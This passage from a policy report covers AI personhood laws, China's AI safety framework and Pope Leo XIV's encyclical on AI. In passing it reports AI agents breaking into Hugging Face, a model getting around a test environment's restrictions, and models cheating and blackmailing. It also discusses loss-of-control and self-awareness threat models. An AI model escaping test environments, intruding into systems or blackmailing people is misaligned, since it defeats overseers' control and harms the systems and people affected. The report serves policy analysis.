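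An AI system could not be an officer, director or manager of a company, and any such appointment would be void. This would change more than the marriage ban, because a company might want to appoint an AI system. It would still be easy to evade, since a human director could sign whatever the software recommended, and nothing in the section would require the director to read it first.

An AI system could not own property. Its assets would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation", which could easily be three different people. If a shop used a rented AI agent to trade currencies and the agent made $10,000, the developer, the shop and the employee who started it would each have some claim under that wording. A contract between them would normally settle who gets the money, as it does now.

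The "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for any harm it caused, even if someone had misused it. Under this rule, the visitor knocked down by the clinic's robot in the earlier European example could apparently claim from the clinic without proving that its staff had been careless. But Claggett also writes that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would add little if owners had to pay anyway. A court would have to decide whether he meant owners to be liable even when they had not been negligent.

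Developers and manufacturers would be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm. They would not be liable for a user's misuse unless someone proved negligence or a design defect. This is close to existing product liability law, but it fits chatbots badly. Suppose a chatbot encourages suicide when a 15-year-old asks about it. The company could argue that the child, as the user, "directed" the AI. The parents could reply that the company is itself an owner, since Claggett's definition of "owner" includes anyone who operates a system, and they might well win. Still, the bill would give the company an argument that a sponsor worried about accountability presumably didn't intend.

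The remaining sections cover safety and company structure. A developer could not reduce its liability by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". Owners and developers would have to report serious accidents to "the relevant authorities", though the bill does not name any. If a parent company put a risky AI system into a subsidiary and deliberately left the subsidiary with too little money to pay for damage, an injured person could pursue the parent. These sections bear most directly on human responsibility, and all of them could become law without the declaration about sentience.

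Claggett chairs the House committee that has House Bill 469, which would prevent AI marriage. After the November 2026 election, he told News 5 Cleveland that none of the eight AI bills before his committee, including this one, was ready for a vote (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*). Another of the bills would fine developers up to $50,000 when their models encourage self-harm, and Claggett objected that developers were not the problem. If the legislature does not pass House Bill 469 before its two-year term ends on 31 December, lawmakers will have to reintroduce it.

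### Experience and legal status

The Ohio bill combines a claim that no AI system can feel with a rule that no AI system can be a legal person. The rule does not depend on the claim. Under American law, there are already entities with every combination of sentience and legal personhood.

| | Legal person | Not a legal person |
|---|---|---|
| Has experiences | An adult human | A dog |
| Has no experiences | A company | A hammer |

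Maynard told Public Radio Tulsa, in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. For Ohio, a dog is the more useful comparison. As Alexander and Simon argue, nobody can marry an animal, and legislatures did not need to declare that animals lack feelings to prevent it. Ohio also punishes people for cruelty to dogs, which makes sense only if dogs can suffer. A legislature could likewise refuse AI personhood and leave the question of whether AI has feelings to scientists and philosophers.

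Four states have enacted laws on AI personhood, but none of these laws declares that AI cannot feel. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin included such a declaration, but none of them has passed.

Claggett means the Ohio declaration literally, although its phrase "for all purposes under the laws of this state" supports reading it as a legal fiction. In 1893 the US Supreme Court similarly treated tomatoes, which are botanically fruits, as vegetables for the purposes of a tariff. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) quotes Claggett's view that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient", and his remark that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. He bases this on the doctrine of *imago Dei*, that humans alone bear God's image. The donkey remark is a good argument for the rule about legal status, but it doesn't support the claim about experience, since donkeys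 can presumably feel.

The sponsors' other reasons are not very consistent either. Kalantry studied the records in Idaho and Utah, interviewed Brooks, and concluded that legislators were using human genetics as their test for personhood, which is why they count embryos as people and exclude AI. But both states made sure that companies, which have no genes, remained legal persons. If the justification is that it is useful to be able to sue a company, then the test for nonhuman things is usefulness, and the sponsors would need to show that AI personhood could never be useful.

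### Could owners hide behind an AI?

Many sponsors think AI personhood would be harmful because owners could use an AI person to escape liability. According to AI Humanist's *What is a person?*, Claggett wants to block the defence "it wasn’t me, the AI did it". Maynard worried that the makers of self-driving cars would blame accidents on the software.

Several legal scholars who are unenthusiastic about these bills share the worry, and Kalantry opposes AI personhood largely because of it. As with the European Parliament's electronic persons, a company could put too little money into the fund that pays injured people. Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay what its subsidiary owes, but they seldom do.

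The danger exists only if a legislature or court grants AI personhood, and none has. Software is property in every American state, so a carmaker cannot shift its liability to the car. It can try other defences, such as arguing that the system acted autonomously and nobody could have foreseen the result. California has passed a law that stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence, which deals with Claggett's worry directly without addressing personhood or feelings. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN, in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, that settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service would also help, because the liability rules for the two are very different.

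Some scholars think personhood could make AI safer. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that they have something the law can take away. An agent that wanted computing power and had $5,000 to spend on it would have a reason to avoid a $5,000 fine. Fines could deter an agent that isn't conscious, just as they can deter a company, but only if the agent has stable goals, expects to be caught, and cannot get the computing power some other way.

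Those are big assumptions about systems that people already struggle to supervise. Owning property would also give a badly behaved system the means to do more damage, as AI Frontiers concedes, and if AI persons could vote, one company could create a bloc of voters by copying its system. The article therefore suggests narrower bans, such as on AI voting or AI access to bank accounts. These would address loss of control better than a general ban on personhood, since a program can move money through someone else's account without being a legal person.

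### Are the laws premature?

Rost complains that each of these laws closes the question of personhood "permanently". None has a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, and none requires a review of the science. The laws also don't distinguish current AI systems from later ones, although AI researchers in one survey typically thought there was a real chance that AI would have inner experience within ten years.

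A state legislature can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, so they do not deny AI sentience and personhood permanently. Most statutes have no sunset clause, though, and the better objection is that somebody has to want the repeal. An AI system that turned out to suffer could not vote or donate to a campaign, and a legislator who took up its cause would probably be mocked in another Colbert monologue.

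Rost also compares the bills to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, after which federal research on gun violence almost stopped for two decades, although Congress had not banned it. The comparison is weak because Congress paid for the gun research and had just shown that it disliked that work, whereas Ohio pays for very little consciousness research.

His proposals for revision are more convincing. A state could add a ten-year sunset clause, or require legislators to reconsider the law if the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that the evidence had changed materially. Britain's 2022 law on animal sentience offers a precedent. It covers vertebrates, and the government added octopuses, crabs and lobsters to the bill after a scientific review found strong evidence that they can feel. Ministers can add other invertebrates later.

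Alexander and Simon point to the model American law on brain death as another example of how a law can keep up with science. Its text has barely changed since 1981 because it refers to "accepted medical standards", which doctors update themselves. Researchers have no accepted test for machine consciousness that a law could refer to, which is a good reason for a legislature to leave the subject alone.

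Reneau gives the sponsors' best reply in *Machines Are Tools. People Are Persons*, a post on her campaign site. She argues that if the law does not settle whether "person" includes advanced AI, the decision will fall to judges, whom voters did not choose for that job. The word matters because it determines who can sue, make contracts and hold office. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) gives her argument some legal support. Judges reason by analogy and have already extended rights such as free speech to corporations, so a lawyer could ask them to do the same for AI.

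So far, American judges have shown no wish to expand legal personhood. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support for expanding corporate-style personhood. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law. In animal cases, courts have repeatedly told campaigners to take their demands to legislatures, which Liebman sees as a lack of courage.

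Even so, Reneau's reply is a fairly good defence of the law she passed, since some default has to apply, an elected legislature is a sensible body to choose it, and a definition is easy to amend. But it is a poor defence of the Ohio declaration. A court would not have to decide whether AI can feel in order to interpret "person", so a legislature doesn't need to decide that first.

### Suleyman's argument against AI that seems conscious

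Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wants companies to prevent the problem through design. In his August 2025 essay *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*, he predicted that within two or three years companies could build "seemingly conscious AI", a system with all the outward signs of consciousness. He thought this would take no scientific breakthrough, because a developer could combine fluent conversation, a long memory, a distinct personality, some goals and a habit of talking about the system's own experiences.

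Suleyman saw no evidence that any existing system was conscious, but his argument does not depend on whether one is. He argued that if enough people believe a machine has feelings, they will campaign for its rights, welfare and perhaps citizenship, and will contest every decision to restrict it or switch it off. He asked companies not to claim or suggest that their systems are conscious, and to design them not to profess feelings such as shame or jealousy. He also called research into the welfare of AI models premature and dangerous, which put him at odds with Anthropic.

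State laws that deny AI personhood cannot prevent people from becoming attached to chatbots. Ramos married one without regard to New York law, and Tennessee's Public Chapter 781 will not stop a teenager from confiding in one. Chatbot design might make a difference, and some states have started to regulate it. HPPR lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among those that passed laws in 2026 on how chatbots interact with people, especially children. Many states want companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

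Suleyman's warnings are commercially difficult to heed because people like much of what he warns against. Memory and personality make an assistant more useful and pleasant, and Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, has both. In October 2025, two months after the essay, Microsoft gave Copilot an optional animated face called Mico that reacts to what users say.

If developers train a model never to mention feelings, its silence will be no better evidence of whether it has them than LaMDA's talk of death was. Researchers studying that question would then have to rely almost entirely on the model's internal workings, which they understand only in part.

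## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from the Chinese standards body TC260, lists 26 safety risks, the last of which is that AI may become self-aware and try to seize control from people. Some American legislators, by contrast, want the law to declare that AI cannot be self-aware. The European Parliament dropped self-aware robots from its robotics resolution in 2017.

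### Who wrote it, and what force it has

TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 published version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during national cybersecurity week. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 include leading research laboratories and universities, as well as companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

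The framework is not legally binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from NIST, the American standards institute, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. For example, version 1.0 called for both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. Four months later, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and by October 2025 some labelling standards were in effect.

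There is no sign that Chinese public opinion influenced the framework's drafting. The regulator's announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, credits AI institutions, research institutes and companies. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) has a similar list for version 3.0, and neither announcement mentions a public consultation, although the regulator did ask for public comments on its binding rules for generative AI in 2023. Version 1.0 calls on developers to listen to public opinion and calls for a complaints channel, but this gives the public a role only after experts have decided what the risks are. Popular fear also probably doesn't explain the passage on self-awareness, since surveys often find people in China more optimistic about AI than Americans.

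### The passage on self-awareness

Version 1.0 of the framework divides risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data, and application risks come from how people use it, such as automated cyberattacks. Version 2.0 adds "derivative" risks, which are wider effects on society and the environment, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also introduces five levels of severity, based on how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. The same model would presumably rank higher running a power grid than recommending songs.

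The table compares the two versions of the self-awareness passage. The version 1.0 wording is from TC260's own English text. The version 2.0 wording is quoted in English in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Class of risk | Application risks, under "ethical risks" | Derivative risks |
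| What sets it off | "the fast development of AI technologies" | Sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence |
| How likely | "there is a risk" | "it cannot be excluded" |
| What AI might do | Acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek outside power | The same four things |
| The danger | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | AI "vying with humanity for control" |

The drafters seem to have become less certain, but this is probably an effect of translation. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, also uses "could not be ruled out" in its translation of the 2024 passage, so TC260's translators may have dropped a qualification from the Chinese. The leap in intelligence is a real addition. If AI improves suddenly, people will have little time to build controls after they see the danger.

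The Chinese terms are about as loose as the English ones. The usual word for self-awareness, 自我意识 (*ziwo yishi*), contains the ordinary word for consciousness, so it could mean that a system represents itself or that it has experiences. Loss of control is 失控 (*shikong*), which Chinese speakers also use for a skidding car. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing about AI. In general use, the term can mean that something no longer works as people intend or that people can no longer manage it.

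The drafters use "loss of control" just as broadly. In version 1.0 the phrase also covers failures of AI in finance or transport after improper use or an outside attack. Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might use AI to learn how to make them, in which case the AI would be obeying its user. Counting how often the phrase appears will therefore overstate how much the drafters worry about machines escaping human control.

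### What the countermeasures would do

Version 1.0 ends with a table that matches each risk to technical countermeasures. The only one listed for a self-aware AI that seeks power is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". This is surprisingly narrow, because it depends on where people use a system. It would not obviously cover an experimental model that copied itself out of a company's laboratory. Some of the general measures might help more, such as registering systems whose computing power passes a certain threshold.

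Version 2.0 is more specific. Sheehan and Singer quote its proposal for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations, and a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that humans should keep the final decision. A circuit breaker automatically cuts off a system that crosses some limit, as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. That partly answers Wiener's worry about operators who have an off switch but don't know when to use it, if someone has chosen the right limit.

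All these measures address what a system does, and none requires anyone to determine whether it is self-aware. The drafters could remove the reference to self-awareness without changing the measures.

Chinese researchers run what they describe as tests of self-awareness. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published four months before version 1.0 of the framework, mentions Chinese work to evaluate "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. The framework's drafters may well have taken the idea from this research. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added "model self-awareness" to its safety benchmark in February 2026, along with deception and loss of control.

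Tests of this kind usually measure situational awareness rather than experience. CAICT has also used "self-awareness" for something weaker. In a report that AI Safety in China summarised, its example of AI developing self-awareness was agents conversing in a non-human language, which machines can do without being self-aware. ShanghaiTech University's *人工智能意识前沿* (2026) is more careful. It finds no conclusive evidence that current models have subjective experience, but treats their capacity for cheating and blackmail as a real and growing problem.

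### Labour in Marxist terms

Version 1.0 of the framework contains one vague sentence about work. It says AI might bring "tremendous changes in production tools and relations" and alter traditional views on employment, fertility and education, which would challenge the stability of the social order. Version 2.0 is much blunter. It says labour loses value as capital, technology and data become more important, "resulting in a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

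They present this as a change in the "forces and relations of production", a phrase from Karl Marx. The forces of production are workers' abilities and the tools, materials and techniques they use. The relations of production are who owns these things and who works for whom. Marx thought that social revolution would follow when the forces outgrew the relations. This may help explain why officials of a ruling Communist Party discuss jobs and social order together.

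Version 1.0 of the framework describes the threat to the social order much as Wiener did in 1948. But Wiener offered to help a union respond, whereas version 1.0 proposes filters against discrimination and the same emergency controls as for self-aware AI, which would do little for a worker whose job had disappeared.

Chinese officials' version of the "industrial revolution" is "a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation" (新一轮科技革命和产业变革). They mostly use the phrase to promise growth, as the White House does with its own. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) opens by crediting AI with leading this transformation, then discusses the government's "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. It turns next to safety, which it describes as the "core" that has to sit inside the "flywheel" of development.

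### New measures in 2026

In May 2026 China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say. China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the safety group Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first.

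China's leaders also spoke publicly about human control of AI. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned of humanity "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an automatically generated summary. In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute, collected such statements to show China is willing to cooperate, so its selection probably favours encouraging ones.

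In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) two weeks later, with a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents. In its preface, the framework states that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The passage expresses this worry without mentioning self-awareness.

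China's strictest new rule related to machine minds concerns users' feelings. Version 2.0 of the framework had warned that people could become emotionally dependent on humanlike AI, and in 2026 China adopted a binding rule on AI companions. Its main restriction is a ban on AI partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

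China still has no general AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the legislature included one in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft.

### Real concern or a declaration?

Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers extreme risks one of the most important additions to version 2.0 because they brought existential risk into Chinese policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory argued that the framework protects humanity's long-term survival. Both wrote official commentaries, so their praise is not strong evidence. Zheng Nanning's warning is stronger evidence. He briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025 and warned that summer about loss of control through recursive self-improvement, according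 to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

Sheehan and Singer think the main audience for the framework is domestic, since Chinese standards bodies have acted on it and TC260 releases it at a Chinese event rather than at the United Nations. TC260 also publishes the framework in English, and its drafters call for international cooperation, so a sceptic could say the passage is there to impress foreigners.

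The more serious doubt is whether Chinese policy gives priority to catastrophic risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observes that such risk entered policy through non-binding documents, while the binding rules emphasise content safety. "Safety" in those rules is largely political. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions sold as a supplement to a national standard for generative AI. The questions test, for instance, whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a potential threat to state power.

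Other official documents suggest that loss of control is a fairly low priority. CAICT rated self-awareness and loss of control "medium-low priority" because they would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. Version 3.0 still describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

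The two readings are easier to reconcile if one treats loss of control and self-awareness separately. Concern about control looks increasingly real, because officials are now writing rules for agents and have incidents to justify them. This concern also fits the party's other interests, since an AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. The language about self-awareness looks mostly declaratory, because no countermeasure depends on it. Even on control, a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that the government had put AI safety on the agenda without deciding what it thinks.

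Beijing takes loss of control seriously but does not want to slow AI development. According to CNA, on the day version 3.0 appeared, a *China Daily* editorial dismissed American executives' calls for slower development as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as a technology they can govern through standards, testing and state oversight while continuing to develop it.

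## The Catholic Church and Magnifica Humanitas

Four months before China released version 3.0 of its framework, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026). An encyclical is a letter on Catholic teaching and one of the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. Like the officials in Beijing, Leo wants people to keep control of AI, but he makes law only for Vatican City and has to persuade everyone else. He relies on two older ideas, that people's power has outgrown their responsibility and that the world is going through another industrial revolution.

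### Power without responsibility

Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and philosopher, made the first argument in *The End of the Modern World* (1950). The Nazis had forced him out of his university post in Berlin, and he no longer believed that every increase in power was progress. He thought people had learned to control nature but not their own use of that power.

Pope Francis, who started a doctorate on Guardini in the 1980s but never finished it, quoted him repeatedly in *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment. In paragraph 105, Francis repeats Guardini's complaint that contemporary man "has not been trained to use power well", and adds that technology has advanced without "a development in human responsibility, values and conscience". In paragraph 104, he lists nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology, and warns of the risk when a small part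 of humanity holds such power.

Guardini's worry is different from Wiener's. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory would have stopped the machine if he had known in time what it was doing. In Guardini's case, the owner knows and lets the machine run because it is profitable or because a rival has one too, so an off switch would not help.

The argument is hard to test because nobody has a measure of responsibility to compare with the growth of power. Nuclear weapons are probably the best test case. Since 1950, governments have built far more destructive bombs, but they have also signed treaties limiting them and have not used one in war. That suggests responsibility can grow, though several close calls suggest that luck helped.

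In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture applied the argument to AI in a joint note, *Antiqua et nova*. They wrote that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, and that only the human being is a moral agent. They added that AI often makes workers adapt to the pace of machines, when the machines could have been designed to suit the workers. They also said that the fear of autonomous weapons threatening humanity's survival deserved serious attention. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* describes the note as ethical groundwork that Leo's encyclical later raised to the full authority of papal social teaching.

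### Why he is called Leo

Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum* on 15 May 1891. He wrote that a small number of very rich men had laid a yoke little better than slavery on the labouring poor. He rejected socialism and defended private property, but he did not think a wage was fair just because a worker had agreed to it. He argued that a worker who takes bad terms out of fear of something worse is a victim of force, and that a wage must at least support a frugal worker. He also defended workers' right to form associations and asked the state to protect the poor and limit child labour. Machines hardly appear in the text, which is about the contract between owners and workers.

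Two days after his election on 8 May 2025, Leo XIV (2025) told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly because Leo XIII had addressed "the social question in the context of the first great industrial revolution". He said the Church now offered its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI. Crux's *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Catholics widely regard Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* as the foundation of that teaching.

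Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). That day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, which popes have often marked with a new document on the economy, as Pius XI did in 1931 and John Paul II in 1991. The date is a cue for Catholic readers to treat AI as a matter of justice between people, much like wages, and not only as an engineering problem.

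Leo XIV wrote at an earlier stage of technological change than Leo XIII did. Leo XIII wrote about a century after steam-powered factories began to spread in Britain and 43 years after the *Communist Manifesto*, while Leo XIV wrote three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Leo XIV therefore has a better chance than Leo XIII had of influencing the technology while people are still building it, but he knows much less about what it will do.

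### What Leo wrote about AI

Leo later summarized the encyclical, with references, in a speech to AI researchers, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)* (Leo XIV, 2026). The table follows those references, apart from paragraph 4.

| Subject | Paragraphs | Leo's position |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in general | 4 | It is not in itself "a force antagonistic to humanity" |
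| Regulation | 64 | The world needs effective international institutions to protect the common good |
| Who benefits | 71–72, 161 | Justice includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge |
| Responsibility | 97, 104 | People must guide and change AI's applications, and reject them when necessary |
| Machine experience | 99 | AI systems have no experiences, no body, and no joy or pain |
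| Weapons | 110 | AI must be "disarmed" |
| Human control | 198–200 | Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force stay under human oversight |

In the speech, Leo requires this oversight to be "effective, informed and responsible". "Informed" is the most demanding of these words. Suppose a border officer has to approve or reject 200 software alerts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.4 minutes. If the software shows only a risk score, the officer can stop any decision but has little basis for doing so. This arrangement would satisfy a law that only required a human in the process, but it would not meet Leo's requirement that oversight be informed.

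Leo's main concern about work is ownership. Straight Arrow News' *Will Pope Leo’s call to protect humanity in the AI era clash* quotes his warning that when knowledge and technology stay in a few hands, this "contradicts the universal destination of goods", the Catholic principle that the earth's goods are meant for everyone, so private property is legitimate but comes with duties. Paragraph 99 adds that machines do not know "from within" what work means. John Paul II argued in 1981 that work gets its dignity from the person who does it. On that view, a machine can replace a bookkeeper's output without replacing everything the job was for.

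In paragraph 99, Leo denies that AI has consciousness or sentience, as this report uses the words. Elsewhere in the encyclical, in a line Straight Arrow News also quotes, he writes that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create "a conscience that discerns good from evil". Conscience differs from consciousness, although Italian uses *coscienza* for both. The line about conscience is also broader, because it covers every future system, while paragraph 99 describes AI in the present tense.

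Leo states all this as fact and proposes no test. A language model can already give a sensible answer to a moral question, but he would presumably reply that this is not conscience because the model has nothing at stake. By that reasoning, as with Jefferson's sonnet standard of 1949, no performance could count as evidence. This fits the Catholic view that human intelligence belongs to a union of body and soul, but a reader who does not hold that view may reasonably ask why experience needs a body.

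The disagreement was visible at the launch, where the guests included Chris Olah of Anthropic, a company that calls the moral status of its own models deeply uncertain. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) thanked "Mr Olah" for coming and accepted his invitation "to walk together".

Leo's account of tools has also shifted somewhat. In June 2025, Vatican News (2025) reported a message in which he called AI "above all" a tool and said that tools take much of their moral character from their users' intentions. In September 2026 he told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that every technology reflects "a particular understanding of the human person", according to Aleteia's *The future of science according to Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but the second puts more of the responsibility on the system's designers. That seems right for AI, since a chatbot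 designed to keep people talking can harm even a user who only wants company.

### The speech on rights and personhood

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, held the 30 October meeting jointly with the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. According to *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, participants discussed how to keep real human control over increasingly autonomous systems. Stuart Russell told them that the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines and themselves admitted a large probability that success would kill everyone.

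Leo did not mention extinction or superintelligence in any of his five considerations. He came closest when he said that a reliable system serving people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. That is a reason to refuse some systems even if they would probably do no harm, and it does not depend on predicting human extinction.

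Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* quotes the pope in English as saying, "Machines are tools, not persons." He said that granting AI rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". Like the Ohio bill's rule on personhood, this argument does not depend on whether machines can feel.

*Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter that strongly supports the pope, connects the passage to Megan Garcia, whom Leo met in November 2025. Her 14-year-old son died in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. The article argues that if a company could present its model as having rights, it could answer such a family without naming any person as responsible.

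Garcia sued Character.AI, whose best-known early defence was that the constitutional right to free speech protected what the chatbot wrote. A ban on AI personhood would not have affected that defence. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds.

Leo also treats rights and personhood for AI as one proposal, but the Catholic catechism, like Ohio's law on dogs, protects animals from cruelty without making them persons. A similar rule for AI would leave companies just as liable for harm their systems caused. Leo would object that AI systems cannot suffer, but that objection depends on paragraph 99 rather than on the argument about responsibility.

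### Testing the industrial comparison

The comparison with 1891 is strongest on bargaining power. If one worker in a mill of 500 refuses a low wage, the owner loses a five-hundredth of the output, while the worker loses an entire income. For this reason, Leo XIII did not accept a worker's consent as proof that a wage was fair, and he wanted workers to form associations. A freelance translator whose client now offers half the old rate for correcting machine output is in much the same position.

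The comparison with the industrial era also works fairly well for ownership. Training the most capable models takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can do it, and Straight Arrow News reported estimates valuing Anthropic alone at $900 billion. But some developers let anyone download their models, whereas factory owners' steel mills could not be copied. A small firm can run a downloaded model without asking its developer, although it still needs expensive chips.

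Even the point about bargaining power assumes that owners need workers, which may not last. Leo XIII wrote that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". All 500 workers could stop the mill by walking out, which gave their association its strength. If software takes over 400 of the jobs, the other 100 workers can stop a fifth of the output, unless the rest of the mill depends on their work. In Wiener's factory without employees, there is nobody left to strike. Remedies that don't depend on the owner needing workers, such as taxes or shared ownership, would then have to replace those of 1891.

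The comparison between AI and industrial machinery fails on the question of control. A power loom could crush a hand, but it did not choose what to do next. AI agents select their own steps towards a goal, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Rerum Novarum* offers no guidance on this problem because it deals with people who misuse their power over others, and people are the only actors it considers.

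Calling machines tools keeps Leo's comparison intact and makes clear who should pay for the damage, but it is much less useful to an engineer who has to stop an AI agent. Leo seems to recognise this, since his remark about powerful systems that nobody can control would make no sense for an ordinary tool such as a hammer. The 1891 encyclical he takes as his model therefore helps him least with loss of control, the most original part of his subject.

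### Influence and praise

*Rerum Novarum* shows how an encyclical can slowly influence law. The American priest John A. Ryan developed its teaching on wages into a book, *A Living Wage* (1906), and helped draft Minnesota's 1913 minimum wage law, 22 years after the encyclical. Trade unions and progressive reformers had also been campaigning for such a law.

*Magnifica Humanitas* is less than seven months old, and the clearest changes so far are in the Church itself. Leo set up a Vatican commission on AI in the month the encyclical appeared, to coordinate the work of the Vatican's offices, and the October meeting gave the commission a chance to question experts. Vatican City's own binding rules on AI predate the encyclical and have been in place since January 2025.

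Leo has also taken his case to people who write and administer laws. In June 2025 he told parliamentary delegations from 68 countries that AI must serve people and not replace them, according to 24.hu's *Leó pápa a mesterséges intelligencia veszélyeire figyelmezteti a politikusokat* (2025). After the encyclical, a message went to the United Nations' AI for Good summit in July (Holy See Press Office, 2026). On 21 August he spoke to a network of Catholic legislators whose theme for the year included the "control" of AI (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) reports that a week later he told specialists in public administration that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". These meetings give him a way to influence legislation, but they don't commit legislators to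 anything.

The four American states with laws denying AI personhood passed them before *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared, and Ohio's bill dates from 2025, so these measures are not examples of the pope's influence. If there is a connection, it is that some sponsors and the pope draw on the same belief that only humans bear God's image.

Much of the remaining reaction is praise or publicity. CBCEW's *Magnifica humanitas*, a page from the bishops of England and Wales, provides the text, a video and infographics. Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Archbishop Paul Coakley, president of the US bishops' conference, welcomed the encyclical. Gary Marcus called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders" after the October speech. Such an endorsement may help a campaigner get a meeting, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed a rule or a product.

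In 2020, Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary set of principles such as transparency and impartiality. But companies can easily drop voluntary commitments. Google left a Pentagon AI project in 2018 after staff protests and promised not to build AI for weapons, then withdrew the promise in 2025. Straight Arrow News asks whether companies will follow papal advice that could lower their share price, and Google's record suggests that many would not follow it for long.

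### Too hostile, or too vague?

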